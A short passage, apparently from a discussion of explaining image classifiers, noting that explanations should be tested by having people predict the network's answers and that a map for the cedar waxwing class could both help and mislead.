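A separate test would have to ask people to predict the network's answers, because an explanation that helps with this can mislead someone who is learning what a bird looks like. The map of the cedar waxwing's branch, for example, might do both.
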